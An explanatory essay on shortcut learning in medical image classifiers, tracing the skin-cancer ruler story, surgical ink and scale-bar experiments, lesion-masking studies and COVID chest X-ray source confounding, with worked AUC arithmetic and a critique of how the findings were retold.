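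In the invented asthma example, the treatment is hospital admission. The hospital used to admit every patient, but it stops admitting those with asthma because the model predicts they are at low risk. The model's AUC is about 0.53 while all patients are admitted and falls to 0.46 after the change, because the patients ranked as safest now die at the highest rate. Anyone monitoring the model would notice the problem only after the extra deaths.

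Even then, they would need to know how patients had been treated before the model was introduced to interpret the fall in AUC. Suppose instead that doctors had treated nobody before, and the model led them to treat the high-risk group successfully. Those patients would survive, the old predictions would look wrong, and the AUC would also fall. Under the assumptions of van Amsterdam and colleagues, a falling AUC in a model for picking out high-risk patients means harm if everybody used to get the treatment and benefit if nobody did. A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would therefore lose some that were helping patients.

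A model's accuracy can also improve when acting on its predictions harms patients. The paper describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with terminal cancer and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy. In an example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20 without. When the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, 20 more people die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

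A model is well calibrated if about 10% of patients die when it predicts 10%, but checking this doesn't show whether the model is safe to act on. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after doctors start using it has changed nobody's outcome, so it is useless for the decision. In the asthma example, the model predicts that 5% of patients will die and 20% do, so it fails the check, but a model that saved lives would fail too. A more direct test is a trial that compares how many patients die when doctors have the model and when they don't.

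*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a mistake of this kind could become permanent. In its example, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood is scarce, so a hospital refuses it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. This rules out patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may get worse without the machine, and if the technology improves enough to save them, nobody finds out because none of them receive it.

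Retraining the model on new records can make this worse, because those records contain the results of its own advice. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. In the asthma example, retraining would instead make the model's advice alternate. The new records would show 20% of patients with asthma dying, so the updated model would rank them as the highest risk and the hospital would admit them all again. Their death rate would fall back to 5%, and after the next update the model's advice would be to send them home.

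## Rulers in skin images: a remark and the experiments that came after it

The ruler example, like the asthma example, starts with something doctors do: dermatologists tend to measure the moles and growths that worry them. Their suspicion is the confounder, because it leads them to include a ruler and is also right more often than chance. A ruler is therefore more likely to appear in a photograph of a cancer than in one of a harmless spot, and a classifier trained on such photographs could learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer.

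Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford University, described the ruler problem in two interviews around the end of 2017. He was referring to a classifier his team had published in January 2017, but he gave no figures and mentioned no test. Other researchers later ran experiments on other classifiers. Most of these experiments dealt with surgical ink, scale bars or images with the lesion covered up, and they are weaker evidence about rulers than they may seem.

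### The Stanford classifier

The model came from *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel, Novoa and colleagues, 2017), published in *Nature*. This time it was a neural network, Google's Inception v3, and the team retrained all its layers on skin images. The team had 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases, from 18 online collections and Stanford's own hospital. The network learned to choose among 757 narrow disease classes, and the team added up the probabilities of the malignant ones to get a probability of cancer.

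At least 21 dermatologists then looked at images of lesions already diagnosed by biopsy and chose whether to biopsy or treat each lesion or to reassure the patient. The three tests used 135, 130 and 111 images. The network had an AUC above 0.91 in each test and did better than most of the dermatologists.

Esteva and colleagues never mention rulers. They include explanation maps for nine example images and write that the network "fixates most of its attention on the lesions themselves" and ignores the background. This is at most weak evidence against the ruler story, because nine images are very few and they matter only if some of them contained a ruler. When Adebayo and colleagues looked only at images without a planted hospital tag, similar maps gave little sign that the model relied on the tag.

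### The first statements about rulers

In December 2017 The Daily Beast published an article on AI in medicine that drew on an interview with Novoa. It describes a problem he and his colleagues had in their study: the algorithm was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler, because rulers were correlated with cancer in the data. Most of this is in the reporter's words. The only direct quotation on the subject is about dermatologists, who in the team's data tended to measure only the lesions that concerned them.

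In *The artificial brain as doctor*, published in Dermatology Times on 1 January 2018, Novoa said that if an image contains a ruler, the algorithm is "more likely to call it cancer", because images with rulers in the team's dataset were more likely to be malignant. He called this a small example of the biases that data can introduce. The magazine mistakenly described Novoa as the study's lead author.

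The scientific reference for the story is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to two letters in the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology*. Its five authors included Novoa and two others who had also worked on the *Nature* paper. They wrote that the algorithm seemed more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant, and gave the same reason, but they didn't support this with an experiment.

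All three statements therefore come from the same group, within a year, and concern the same line of work. They claim that rulers were more common in the malignant images and that the network responded to the rulers. The first claim is easy to believe, and the team could have checked it by counting, but the second is harder to establish.

Suppose that 60 of 100 images with rulers show cancer, and 20 of 100 images without rulers do. A perfect classifier that does not use the rulers will label 60 images in the first group and 20 in the second as cancer. Someone reviewing its answers could correctly report that it is three times as likely to label an image as cancer when the image contains a ruler. The Stanford researchers may have gone further and informally tried adding or erasing rulers. They had the images and the network, so their impression deserves some weight, but they never described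 how they formed it.

The second claim is more plausible because dermatologists had labelled the images from the online collections, in many cases without a biopsy. In those images, a doctor's suspicion of cancer could have led to both the ruler and the label, so the two would have appeared together even when the suspicion was wrong. Learning about rulers would then have helped the network match its training labels more than it helped it find cancer. The images in the main tests all had biopsy results, which limits how far this could have inflated the published scores.

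A ruler is also somewhat relevant to the diagnosis. Melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles, and doctors count a diameter of more than 6 millimetres as a warning sign. A photograph alone doesn't show how big a lesion is, because the camera's distance can vary. A network could in principle make legitimate use of the ruler by reading the size off its markings, as a dermatologist would. Novoa's explanation, however, is about the ruler's presence, which is simpler to learn than how to read the markings.

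Outsiders can't settle the matter. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, a 2019 paper on the same kind of classifier, says that the Stanford team's results can't be reproduced because the team released neither the training data nor the test data. That criticism is slightly unfair, since Esteva and colleagues say that the test images behind their findings are available from two named archives. But permission rules kept the training images private, and those images contain the rulers that matter most.

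The interviews also suggest that missed cancers are a more serious danger than false alarms. In the usual version of the story, a ruler next to a harmless mole sets off a false alarm. But Novoa's team hoped to turn the algorithm into a smartphone app, and few people photographing their own moles would put a ruler beside them. A network that had learned to expect rulers next to cancers might then give a lower score to a cancer photographed without one.

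### How many rulers a "ruler detector" would need

People who tell the story sometimes go further and claim that the Stanford system only detected rulers. Simple arithmetic shows how much that would require.

Let *m* be the share of malignant test images that contain a ruler and *b* the share of benign ones. A pure ruler detector gives a high score to every image with a ruler and a low score to every other image. Given a random malignant image and a random benign one, it ranks them correctly if only the malignant image has a ruler, which happens with probability *m*(1 − *b*). There is a tie if both images have one or neither does, and the AUC counts a tie as half. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

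AUC = ½ + (*m* − *b*)/2

If 30% of malignant images and 10% of benign ones contained rulers, the detector would score 0.60. For it to score 0.91, the shares would have to differ by 82 percentage points, for example with rulers in 90% of the malignant test images and only 8% of the benign ones. The gap would have to be that large in all three tests, one of which used images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors hold against the skin.

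Nobody has reported anything close to that. It's also hard to see how the team could have missed it, since a dermatologist had gone through the test images to remove those with poor resolution. The dermatologists in the comparison were given the same images as the network, so rulers that followed the diagnosis so closely would have helped them too. The network may have raised its estimate somewhat when an image contained a ruler, but most of its accuracy must have come from something else.

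### Rulers in public collections

Since the Stanford training images are private, the best available counts come from public collections. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, went through 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, the largest public source of skin images, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which doctors use for teaching. They noted by hand whether each image contained dark corners, hair, the border of the gel that doctors put under a dermatoscope, gel bubbles, rulers, ink, or coloured patches stuck to the skin. The correlations with malignancy were modest for all seven.

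Neural networks can easily detect rulers. When the team trained a separate network only for this task, it reached an AUC of 0.982 on ISIC images, and 0.881 even when a black box covered 90% of the picture. On the Atlas images, the same network reached only 0.703. Rulers probably look different in the two collections, so a classifier that had learned to react to one hospital's rulers might not react to another's. These results don't show that a cancer classifier uses rulers, because the team had explicitly trained these networks to find them.

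*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier research on a newer and bigger collection, ISIC 2020, in which rulers had the opposite association. Ruler marks went with benign lesions, while black frames went with malignant ones. One possible reason is that some of the contributing clinics photograph every mole, including the many harmless ones they are only monitoring, through an instrument with a built-in scale. A classifier that learned to rely on rulers from these images would be less likely to label a lesion as cancer if the image contained one. Novoa's explanation concerned the habits of the doctors behind one dataset and doesn't apply to skin images in general.

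### Surgical ink

The first strong experiment on anything like the ruler story tested surgical ink. Surgeons mark the skin with a purple dye called gentian violet before they cut a lesion out, so a neural network could learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer for much the same reason as a ruler. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Julia Winkler and colleagues, tested a network approved for use as a medical device in Europe on images of the same 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, with and without ink on the surrounding skin. The team then cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

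| | Without ink | With ink | Ink cropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas caught, of 23 | 22 | 23 | 23 |
| Moles wrongly called melanoma, of 107 | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| Specificity (share of moles correctly called harmless) | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

When there was ink on the skin, the classifier wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless moles as suspicious. This is evidence of reliance in the strict sense, because the classifier's outputs changed even though the lesions were the same.

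The AUC fell much less than the specificity did, so checking only the AUC on this test would have understated the problem. Ink raised the scores of both melanomas and moles, so the melanomas still mostly ranked above the moles, but many more moles crossed the fixed threshold for reporting a melanoma. Ink would disrupt the ranking more in an ordinary clinic, where only some lesions have ink beside them, because a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

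The results on the cropped images are harder to interpret than the difference between the first two columns. The classifier did better on the cropped images than on the original images without any ink, so cropping must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by removing other distractions or making the lesion fill more of the frame.

The experiment doesn't show why the classifier reacted to ink. The obvious explanation is that its training images contained more ink around melanomas, but a test on 130 new lesions can't confirm that. The classifier might also have processed purple streaks a little like the blue and black pigment of some melanomas. Anyone trying to fix it would need to know the cause, because breaking the link between ink and diagnosis in the training images would fix the first problem but might not fix a confusion between ink and pigment.

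### Scale bars

Two years later, Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues came closer to testing rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They tested how scale bars, the small printed scales that some dermatoscopes and cameras add to a picture, affected Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier that its makers had trained on more than 150,000 images. The team prepared seven sets of images of the same 130 lesions, either without a scale bar or with one of several manufacturers' bars added digitally.

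This design is better controlled than the one with real ink. Adding the bar by computer leaves the lighting, angle and lesion unchanged, so only the bar can explain a different answer. Comparing bars from several manufacturers also guards against generalizing from one unusual bar.

Some of the bars made the classifier label many more harmless moles as melanomas. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a study of ways to remove such effects, describes this bias as similar in size to the bias caused by ink. The experiment therefore shows that a commercial neural network can rely on something very like a ruler as a sign of melanoma, which is the direction of bias Novoa described.

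The scale-bar study still isn't a test of Novoa's claim. The Stanford network was a different model with different training images, most of them ordinary photographs. The Daily Beast describes the rulers in that study as the type people use in grade school, which look quite different from a thin printed scale at the edge of a magnified image. *Skin Deep Unlearning* refers to the scale-bar study as work on bias caused by "rulers", which is reasonable shorthand for specialists, but a reader who knows the Stanford story could easily mistake it for confirmation of Novoa's claim.

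The two Winkler experiments are also more worrying than the ruler remark because they tested a system that doctors could buy. A clinic that photographed lesions after marking them for surgery would have run into the problem in ordinary practice. The researchers didn't follow any patients, so these studies don't show whether ink or scale bars ever led to an unnecessary operation.

### Classifying skin cancer without the lesion

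In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images in which they had hidden the lesion, removing more information at each of three stages. First they blacked out the lesion along its outline, which left its shape visible. Then they covered it with a black rectangle, which hid the shape but not the size. Finally, to hide the size too, they made every rectangle large enough to cover about 70% of the picture. They argued that this left nothing a doctor could use.

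The networks still did much better than chance. In the harshest condition the AUC was about 0.71, and it was about the same when the team trained a network on ISIC images and tested it on the Atlas. As a check, they tried completely black images, and the AUC fell to 0.50, as expected.

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment with one more change. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every picture had the same background. This removed the healthy skin, along with any rulers, ink and patches that did not overlap the lesion.

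| What remained of the lesion | ISIC, real background | ISIC, same background for all | Atlas, real background | Atlas, same background for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| A rectangle of its size | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| A rectangle over at least about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

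The figures are AUCs, and the networks in the Atlas columns had trained on ISIC images. In the last row, the lesion was covered and the background replaced, which should have left nothing to learn from, yet the networks scored 0.598 and 0.641. The rectangle itself probably explains this. The team set a minimum size but enlarged the rectangle when a lesion didn't fit, so the largest lesions still had the largest rectangles. They also centred each rectangle on its lesion, which revealed the lesion's position. On the ISIC images, nearly half of the harshest condition's advantage over guessing remained without any real background, so the original result can't be due entirely to rulers, ink and the like.

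Some of the information left in the background may also have been medically relevant. Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that the skin around a lesion can help with diagnosis. Sun-damaged skin, for instance, might reasonably make a doctor more suspicious of a lesion.

The 2019 paper makes its result sound stronger by comparing it with the 0.67 scored by 157 dermatologists in a separate study, who judged a different set of 100 images. Scores depend heavily on the images used. On the Atlas, for example, a standard seven-point checklist filled in from the Atlas's own notes scored 0.917. So it isn't safe to conclude that a network given the edges of a picture does better than a doctor who sees all of it.

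The main limitation, though, is that these networks were trained only on images with the lesion removed, so they had to use whatever cues remained. A classifier trained with the lesion visible may make little use of those cues. The experiment shows how much information about the diagnosis there is outside the lesion, but it doesn't measure how far any normal classifier relies on that information.

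In the first row, networks that had the lesion but no real background scored 0.815 on ISIC images, compared with 0.863 for networks that had both. This suggests that the rulers, ink, patches, frames and surrounding skin together added roughly five points, and rulers were only one of many cues. The advantage is real, but much smaller than you would expect if the networks were mainly detecting rulers.

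Bissoto and colleagues couldn't say which cues were responsible. A network might combine the weak correlations they had counted into a strong cue, but they thought it more likely that the cause was differences between cameras or procedures that are invisible to people. Cues can also be indirect. In one of their examples, a network given neither the lesion nor the background still grouped together several images that contained coloured patches, because the lesions in those images were all towards the left. Someone who looked only at the original images would naturally have concluded that the network had detected the patches.

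### Attempts to remove the effect

The simplest remedy is to remove everything from the image except the lesion. *Skin Deep Unlearning* points out two problems with this. Rulers and ink often cause errors in the software that finds the lesion's outline, and some of them lie on top of the lesion, so outlining it doesn't remove them. A third problem appears in the table above, where the networks without a real background also did worse on the Atlas (0.771 against 0.835). Either the background contains useful information or the two collections share some of the same misleading cues.

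Bissoto and colleagues instead tried to train a network to ignore the cues. In their method, Learning Not to Learn, one part of the network extracts features from an image. Another part uses those features to predict whether the lesion is malignant, and seven more use them to predict whether the image contains a ruler, ink and so on. Whenever those seven succeed, training adjusts the extractor to make their task harder. Ideally, the features end up useful for diagnosis but not for detecting the ruler.

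To test this, they built "trap sets". They chose training images in which the seven cues were strongly associated with one diagnosis, and test images in which the cues were associated with the other. A network that relies on the cues should do badly on such a test. An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.447, which is worse than guessing, and after the forgetting procedure it scored 0.514. On the Atlas, whose images were not chosen this way, the same network improved from 0.722 to 0.760.

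The trap sets show that networks will rely on these cues when the correlation is strong enough. The shortcut was planted, like the snow in the husky example, and exaggerated. Because the correlations for all seven cues reversed together, the result doesn't isolate the effect of rulers. The team concluded that methods for removing bias weren't ready for skin images.

*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* adds the cues instead of removing them. If the software inserts rulers into randomly chosen training images, both malignant and benign, rulers stop predicting the diagnosis and training no longer favors using them. This is easier than erasing real rulers convincingly. Inserting a ruler into an image and running the network again also directly tests whether the network relies on rulers, and the Stanford remark had no such test behind it. In these experiments, the inserted rulers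 changed the classifiers' predictions.

Both methods work only for cues that somebody has already thought of. A developer can insert rulers and ink into images, but would have no obvious cue to insert if the important differences are invisible ones between cameras, as Bissoto and colleagues suggest they may be.

### From remark to fact

Retellings of the husky story turn a deliberate demonstration into an accident, but the Stanford researchers did describe rulers as an unintended problem in their own work. Retellings of the ruler story tend instead to overstate the original claim. Novoa said that a ruler made a cancer label more likely and called it a small example. In the strong version, the network had learned only to detect rulers.

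| Date | Account | What it is about | Support it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Esteva and colleagues | Rulers not mentioned | Nine example maps centred on lesions |
| December 2017 | The Daily Beast | Rulers | Interview with Novoa |
| January 2018 | Dermatology Times | Rulers | Interview with Novoa |
| October 2018 | Narla and colleagues | Rulers | The team's own observation |
| 2021 | *Skin Deep Unlearning* | "Rulers" | The scale-bar experiment |
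| 2023 | *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* | Frames, gel bubbles and ruler marks | Earlier studies of skin datasets |
| 2026 | Pathak and colleagues | Rulers | Stated as established |

The 2023 entry, though careful, overstates earlier findings. It credits two studies, apparently those of Bissoto and colleagues, with showing that artifacts such as ruler marks distort results and are a common source of bias. Bissoto and colleagues suspected this, and their trap sets show that it can happen. But they found only modest correlations for each cue in the ordinary data, and never measured the effect of rulers separately from that of the other six cues.

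The *Nature* paper doesn't contain the ruler story. The source to cite for the remark is Narla and colleagues, but they give no measurement. The Winkler experiments measured how ink and scale bars affected a commercial product. No published count or test supports the claim that the Stanford network was only a ruler detector, and the network's test scores make the claim very unlikely.

There is also no sign in these accounts that rulers caused a patient to be misdiagnosed. Novoa told Dermatology Times that the Stanford study was a proof of concept and that the team was still putting together a clinical trial.

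## COVID chest X-rays: datasets in which the source gave away the answer

In 2020, many research teams trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and many reported accuracies well above 90%. Most took the X-rays of infected patients from one source and the X-rays of everyone else from others, so a network could score well just by recognising where an image came from. Several groups suspected this and ran experiments to test it almost from the start, whereas the ruler story began as a remark.

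### How researchers put the datasets together

At the beginning of the pandemic, nobody had a large collection of COVID X-rays. Doctors in many countries uploaded images to a public repository run by Cohen and colleagues. It held 144 frontal X-rays when Maguolo and Nanni (2020) carried out one of the earliest audits. Their paper, *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describes the repository as the main source of COVID images for most papers on the subject.

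A classifier also needs negative examples. *Explainable Machine Learning for COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification* points out that most public COVID collections had no X-rays of uninfected patients from the same hospitals. Researchers therefore took negative examples from older collections. One team combined 50 images from the Cohen repository with 50 healthy ones from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and reported 98% accuracy. The developers of COVID-Net, one of the first networks designed for this task, started with 183 COVID images, 5,538 images of other pneumonia and 8,066 of healthy lungs. They reported 92% accuracy on a test set with only 31 COVID images.

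Hospitals use different scanners and settings, which leave different patterns in the images. The source is therefore a confounder, and anything that reveals it, such as a letter in the corner or the overall contrast, can serve as a shortcut.

Researchers can often correct for a confounder by comparing patients who share it, such as infected and uninfected patients from the same hospital. They can't do that if every positive image comes from one dataset and every negative image from another. Joseph Janizek, one of the auditors at the University of Washington, calls this "worst-case confounding" and says the usual techniques for reducing a misleading association don't work when the association is perfect.

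A hypothetical network identifies the source of 95% of images correctly but cannot detect the disease. If one collection supplies all the positive images and another all the negative ones, in both training and a held-out test, the network would diagnose 95% of patients in that test correctly. It would do no better than guessing if infected and uninfected patients all came from one new hospital. If the first collection instead supplied the negative test images and the second the positive ones, it would get 5% right. A network that detected the disease would do about equally well in all three tests.

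A few teams avoided the problem by collecting their own X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients. Maguolo and Nanni mention one that trained on 250 patients of each kind and reached an AUC of 0.80, well below the results from merged datasets. The teams used different patients and measures, so we can't tell from the gap how much shortcuts raised the other scores, but we would expect lower scores without them.

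Many researchers could not have checked their data properly for bias, because the datasets were poorly documented. *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues, 2021) found more than a hundred public datasets, but only nine had enough documentation for a proper assessment of bias. Most of the datasets used in the 201 peer-reviewed papers it reviewed were not among the nine. Many were "remixes", the review's term for copies, modifications or mixtures of other datasets. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues, 2021) found that most available datasets combined images from before the pandemic with COVID images from other sources.

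### Recognising the source with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested whether a network could identify an image's source with most of the lungs hidden. They used the Cohen repository and three older collections. Two of these, ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and CheXpert, are very large, and the third, the Kaggle collection, contains 5,863 X-rays of children. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then painted a black square over the middle. The largest square was 300 pixels wide, enough to cover 69% of a square image. They trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, to identify the collection each image came from.

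With the largest black square, the network told pairs of collections apart with AUCs from 0.928, for the Cohen and NIH images, to 0.999. Maguolo and Nanni then tried to hide the source by evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions, but the lowest AUC was still 0.921.

Maguolo and Nanni also trained the network to separate the COVID images from two of the three older collections and tested it on the third, again with the middle of each image blacked out. Recognising the familiar negative collections no longer helped. The AUC fell to 0.68 when they left out the NIH images and 0.62 when they left out CheXpert. When they left out the children's X-rays, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they divided up the COVID images, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the network had learned what NIH and CheXpert images look like and treated anything else as COVID.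 The children's X-rays looked even less like those two collections than the COVID images did.

These experiments show that a network can easily identify an image's source from its edges. They don't show that any published COVID classifier did this, because a network that sees only the edges has to use them. The skin cancer experiments by Bissoto and colleagues, which covered the lesion, have the same limitation. Maguolo and Nanni nevertheless conclude that under several testing protocols "the neural networks are learning patterns in the dataset" that have nothing to do with COVID-19. That was a reasonable suspicion in April 2020, but confirming it required tests of networks that could see the whole image.

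### The University of Washington audit

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, who were each studying for both a medical degree and a doctorate in computer science, wrote it with their supervisor, Su-In Lee. According to a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, they suspected that something other than disease explained the published results, and reasoned in advance that the scarcity of COVID images would produce worst-case confounding.

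DeGrave and Janizek built the networks they audited. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explained that research teams rarely released their trained models and published only directions for making them. The same directions can produce different networks because training involves chance. DeGrave and Janizek therefore designed one network representative of dozens of studies, then made hundreds of variants with small adjustments. The article opens by saying that they audited "hundreds of machine-learning (ML) models", which readers could easily mistake for models built by other people.

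The researchers assembled their training dataset the same way the published studies had. They tested each network on images held back from that dataset and on a separate external dataset that stood in for new hospitals. Performance stayed high on the held-back images and fell sharply on the external ones. According to the Allen School article, accuracy was "reduced by half", which must be a loose description, because half of near-perfect accuracy would be no better than tossing a coin.

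The researchers then trained networks on the external dataset instead. These networks also did worse when tested on data from elsewhere, even though their training images all came from a single region, which should have reduced confounding. Using images from one region isn't enough to remove the shortcut, because two hospitals there can still differ in their scanners and lettering, and a network can use those differences if one hospital supplies most of the infected patients.

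DeGrave and Janizek then looked for the cues themselves, starting with saliency maps, a common explanation method. If *f*(*x*) is a network's COVID score for an image *x*, the importance of pixel *i* in a typical map is

∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

This is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and the software colours each pixel according to it. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, as one would hope. Others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, arrows, or laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The Allen School article treats the diaphragm as irrelevant to the diagnosis. Its irrelevance seems less certain than that of a printed letter, because illness can affect how deeply a patient breathes in, and therefore where the diaphragm sits.

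Saliency maps can mislead; in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, they often highlighted a hospital tag for models that didn't use it. DeGrave and Janizek supported their maps with a generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator alters images, and a discriminator is trained to tell the altered images from real ones. Here the generator was trained to make COVID-negative X-rays look like COVID-positive ones, and the reverse. Comparing an X-ray before and after alteration shows which differences between the two groups the generator had learned.

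They then gave the altered images to the original classifiers, which typically changed their answers. DeGrave concluded that the features the generator changed "were indeed things that the networks we were auditing looked at". This shows only that the classifiers relied on at least some of the changes, because a generator may alter the lettering, the contrast and the lungs all at once, and any one of these could be responsible for the new answer.

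In the most direct test, the team paired positive X-rays with negative ones and swapped the written text within each pair. The networks' performance depended on the text. The swap left the lungs unchanged, so the result is evidence of reliance on the text in the strict sense, like the experiment that added scale bars to images of moles.

### Reversing the sources

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, ran the kind of reversed test that distinguishes a network that detects the source of an X-ray from one that detects the disease. They tested four well-known networks that they had trained themselves and a fifth, COVID-Net, which they downloaded with the weights its developers had released in March 2021.

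Dhont and colleagues used two collections. The first, BIMCV, comes from 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain, and they kept only X-rays of patients who had taken a laboratory test for COVID on the same day. The second, COVIDxB8, is a version of the dataset that COVID-Net's developers assembled. All its negative images come from one earlier competition on detecting pneumonia, and its positive images come from five other repositories.

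In the table, precision is the share of patients labelled COVID who had it, and recall is the share of COVID patients the network identified. Each test used 300 positive and 300 negative X-rays.

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDxB8 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| COVIDxB8 | COVIDxB8 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDxB8 | BIMCV | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41–0.55 |

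The networks trained on the merged dataset looked far better until they were tested on images from elsewhere. COVID-Net's precision fell from 0.99 to 0.55 and its recall from 0.77 to 0.41. These figures imply that its overall accuracy fell from about 88% to about 54%.

Dhont and colleagues then trained the four other networks on positive images from COVIDxB8 and negative images from BIMCV, and tested them with the sources reversed. The networks detected between 4% and 8% of the COVID patients. They had learned to classify BIMCV images as negative, and did so even when the patients were infected.

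The paper's text gives that range as if it applied in both directions, but its table shows seemingly much better results for networks trained on positive BIMCV images and negative COVIDxB8 ones. Those networks detected 42% to 80% of the COVID patients in the reversed test. The precision figures imply that they also labelled more than nine in ten of the uninfected BIMCV patients as COVID, so they too were classifying images by source. The positive COVIDxB8 images came from repositories that were not in their training data, which may be why their results on those images varied so much.

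To find out which features revealed an image's source, the team used software to outline the lungs and set every pixel outside them to zero, which removed any text or symbols around the lungs. The four networks trained on COVIDxB8 did about as well on that dataset's test images as before, and still did much worse on BIMCV. Dhont and colleagues concluded that the bias came from overall differences in the pixels, such as contrast and noise, and not from text. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) also showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts.

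I think the conclusion about text goes too far, because these networks never had any text to learn from. The experiment shows that a network can recognise the source without lettering, but a network trained on images with lettering may still use it, and the Washington team's swapping test shows that some do. The two findings are consistent if the source left several marks on each image and a network could identify it from any of them. If so, painting over the text would not solve the problem.

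Of the four examples, this one has the best evidence that neural networks learn shortcuts nobody planned. The husky classifier's flaw was deliberate, nobody tested the Pittsburgh network for the asthma pattern, and the Stanford team published no test of its remark about rulers. For COVID, independent groups using different data found the same failure. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, from 2021, also concluded that the published networks had probably learned confounding features and would do poorly on data from new sources. The Washington team deliberately built a flawed dataset, but it was copying a flaw that other researchers had introduced by accident, so the shortcut still counts as unplanned. The shortcuts in the Dhont study's reversed datasets are better described as planted.

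### Shortcuts that pass an external test

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also warned that a network can do well on an external test and still rely on shortcuts. This happens when the same shortcut works in more than one hospital.

The patient's position is an example of a shortcut that testing at another hospital can miss. Radiographers normally take a chest X-ray of a standing patient with the beam passing from back to front. For patients too ill to stand, they often bring a portable machine to the bed and take the image from front to back. Suppose that at each of two hospitals, radiographers X-ray 70% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones in bed. A classifier that only detects the bedside view would have an AUC of ½ + (0.7 − 0.2)/2, or 0.75, at both hospitals, by the same formula as for a pure ruler detector, so the external test would not detect the shortcut. If one hospital then started to X-ray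 every patient in bed to limit infection, the AUC there would fall to 0.5.

The result for BIMCV may be a real case of this, though the evidence is weaker. Networks trained on that collection did about equally well on COVIDxB8, which is normally reassuring, but their saliency maps seldom highlighted the inside of the lungs and often highlighted areas where text or symbols can appear. When Dhont and colleagues blanked out everything except the lungs, these networks scored about the same, with recall below 0.70 on the other collection. So the lungs contained enough information for that modest score, but we don't know how much of it the original networks used.

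External tests still matter because they exposed the problem in most of the networks trained on merged data. They work best when the new data break the suspected association, so researchers need to know which association to suspect.

### What the Cambridge review counted

Many statements about the failure of COVID imaging models are based on a review led from the University of Cambridge, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that described models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from X-rays or CT scans.

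| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant by title or abstract | 415 |
| Kept after reading the full text | 319 |
| Documented well enough for detailed review | 61 |
| Describing a model of potential clinical use | 0 |

Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the risk in the other seven was unclear. Only 13 reported an external test, and one of those tests was not external because its dataset included the images used for training. Mistakes like this are easy to make with what the review calls "Frankenstein" datasets, which are combined from other datasets and released under a new name. In one of them, one of the component datasets already contained another.

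MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) makes the stronger claim that Roberts and colleagues looked at 415 published tools and concluded that none were fit for clinical use. They examined only 61 in detail. They excluded 258 papers that left out information others would need to reproduce the work. They say explicitly that this was not a judgement on a model's quality, and that they had to exclude several high-quality papers from well-known journals. Their own abstract makes the mistake easy, though, since it says that "none of the models identified" are of potential clinical use.

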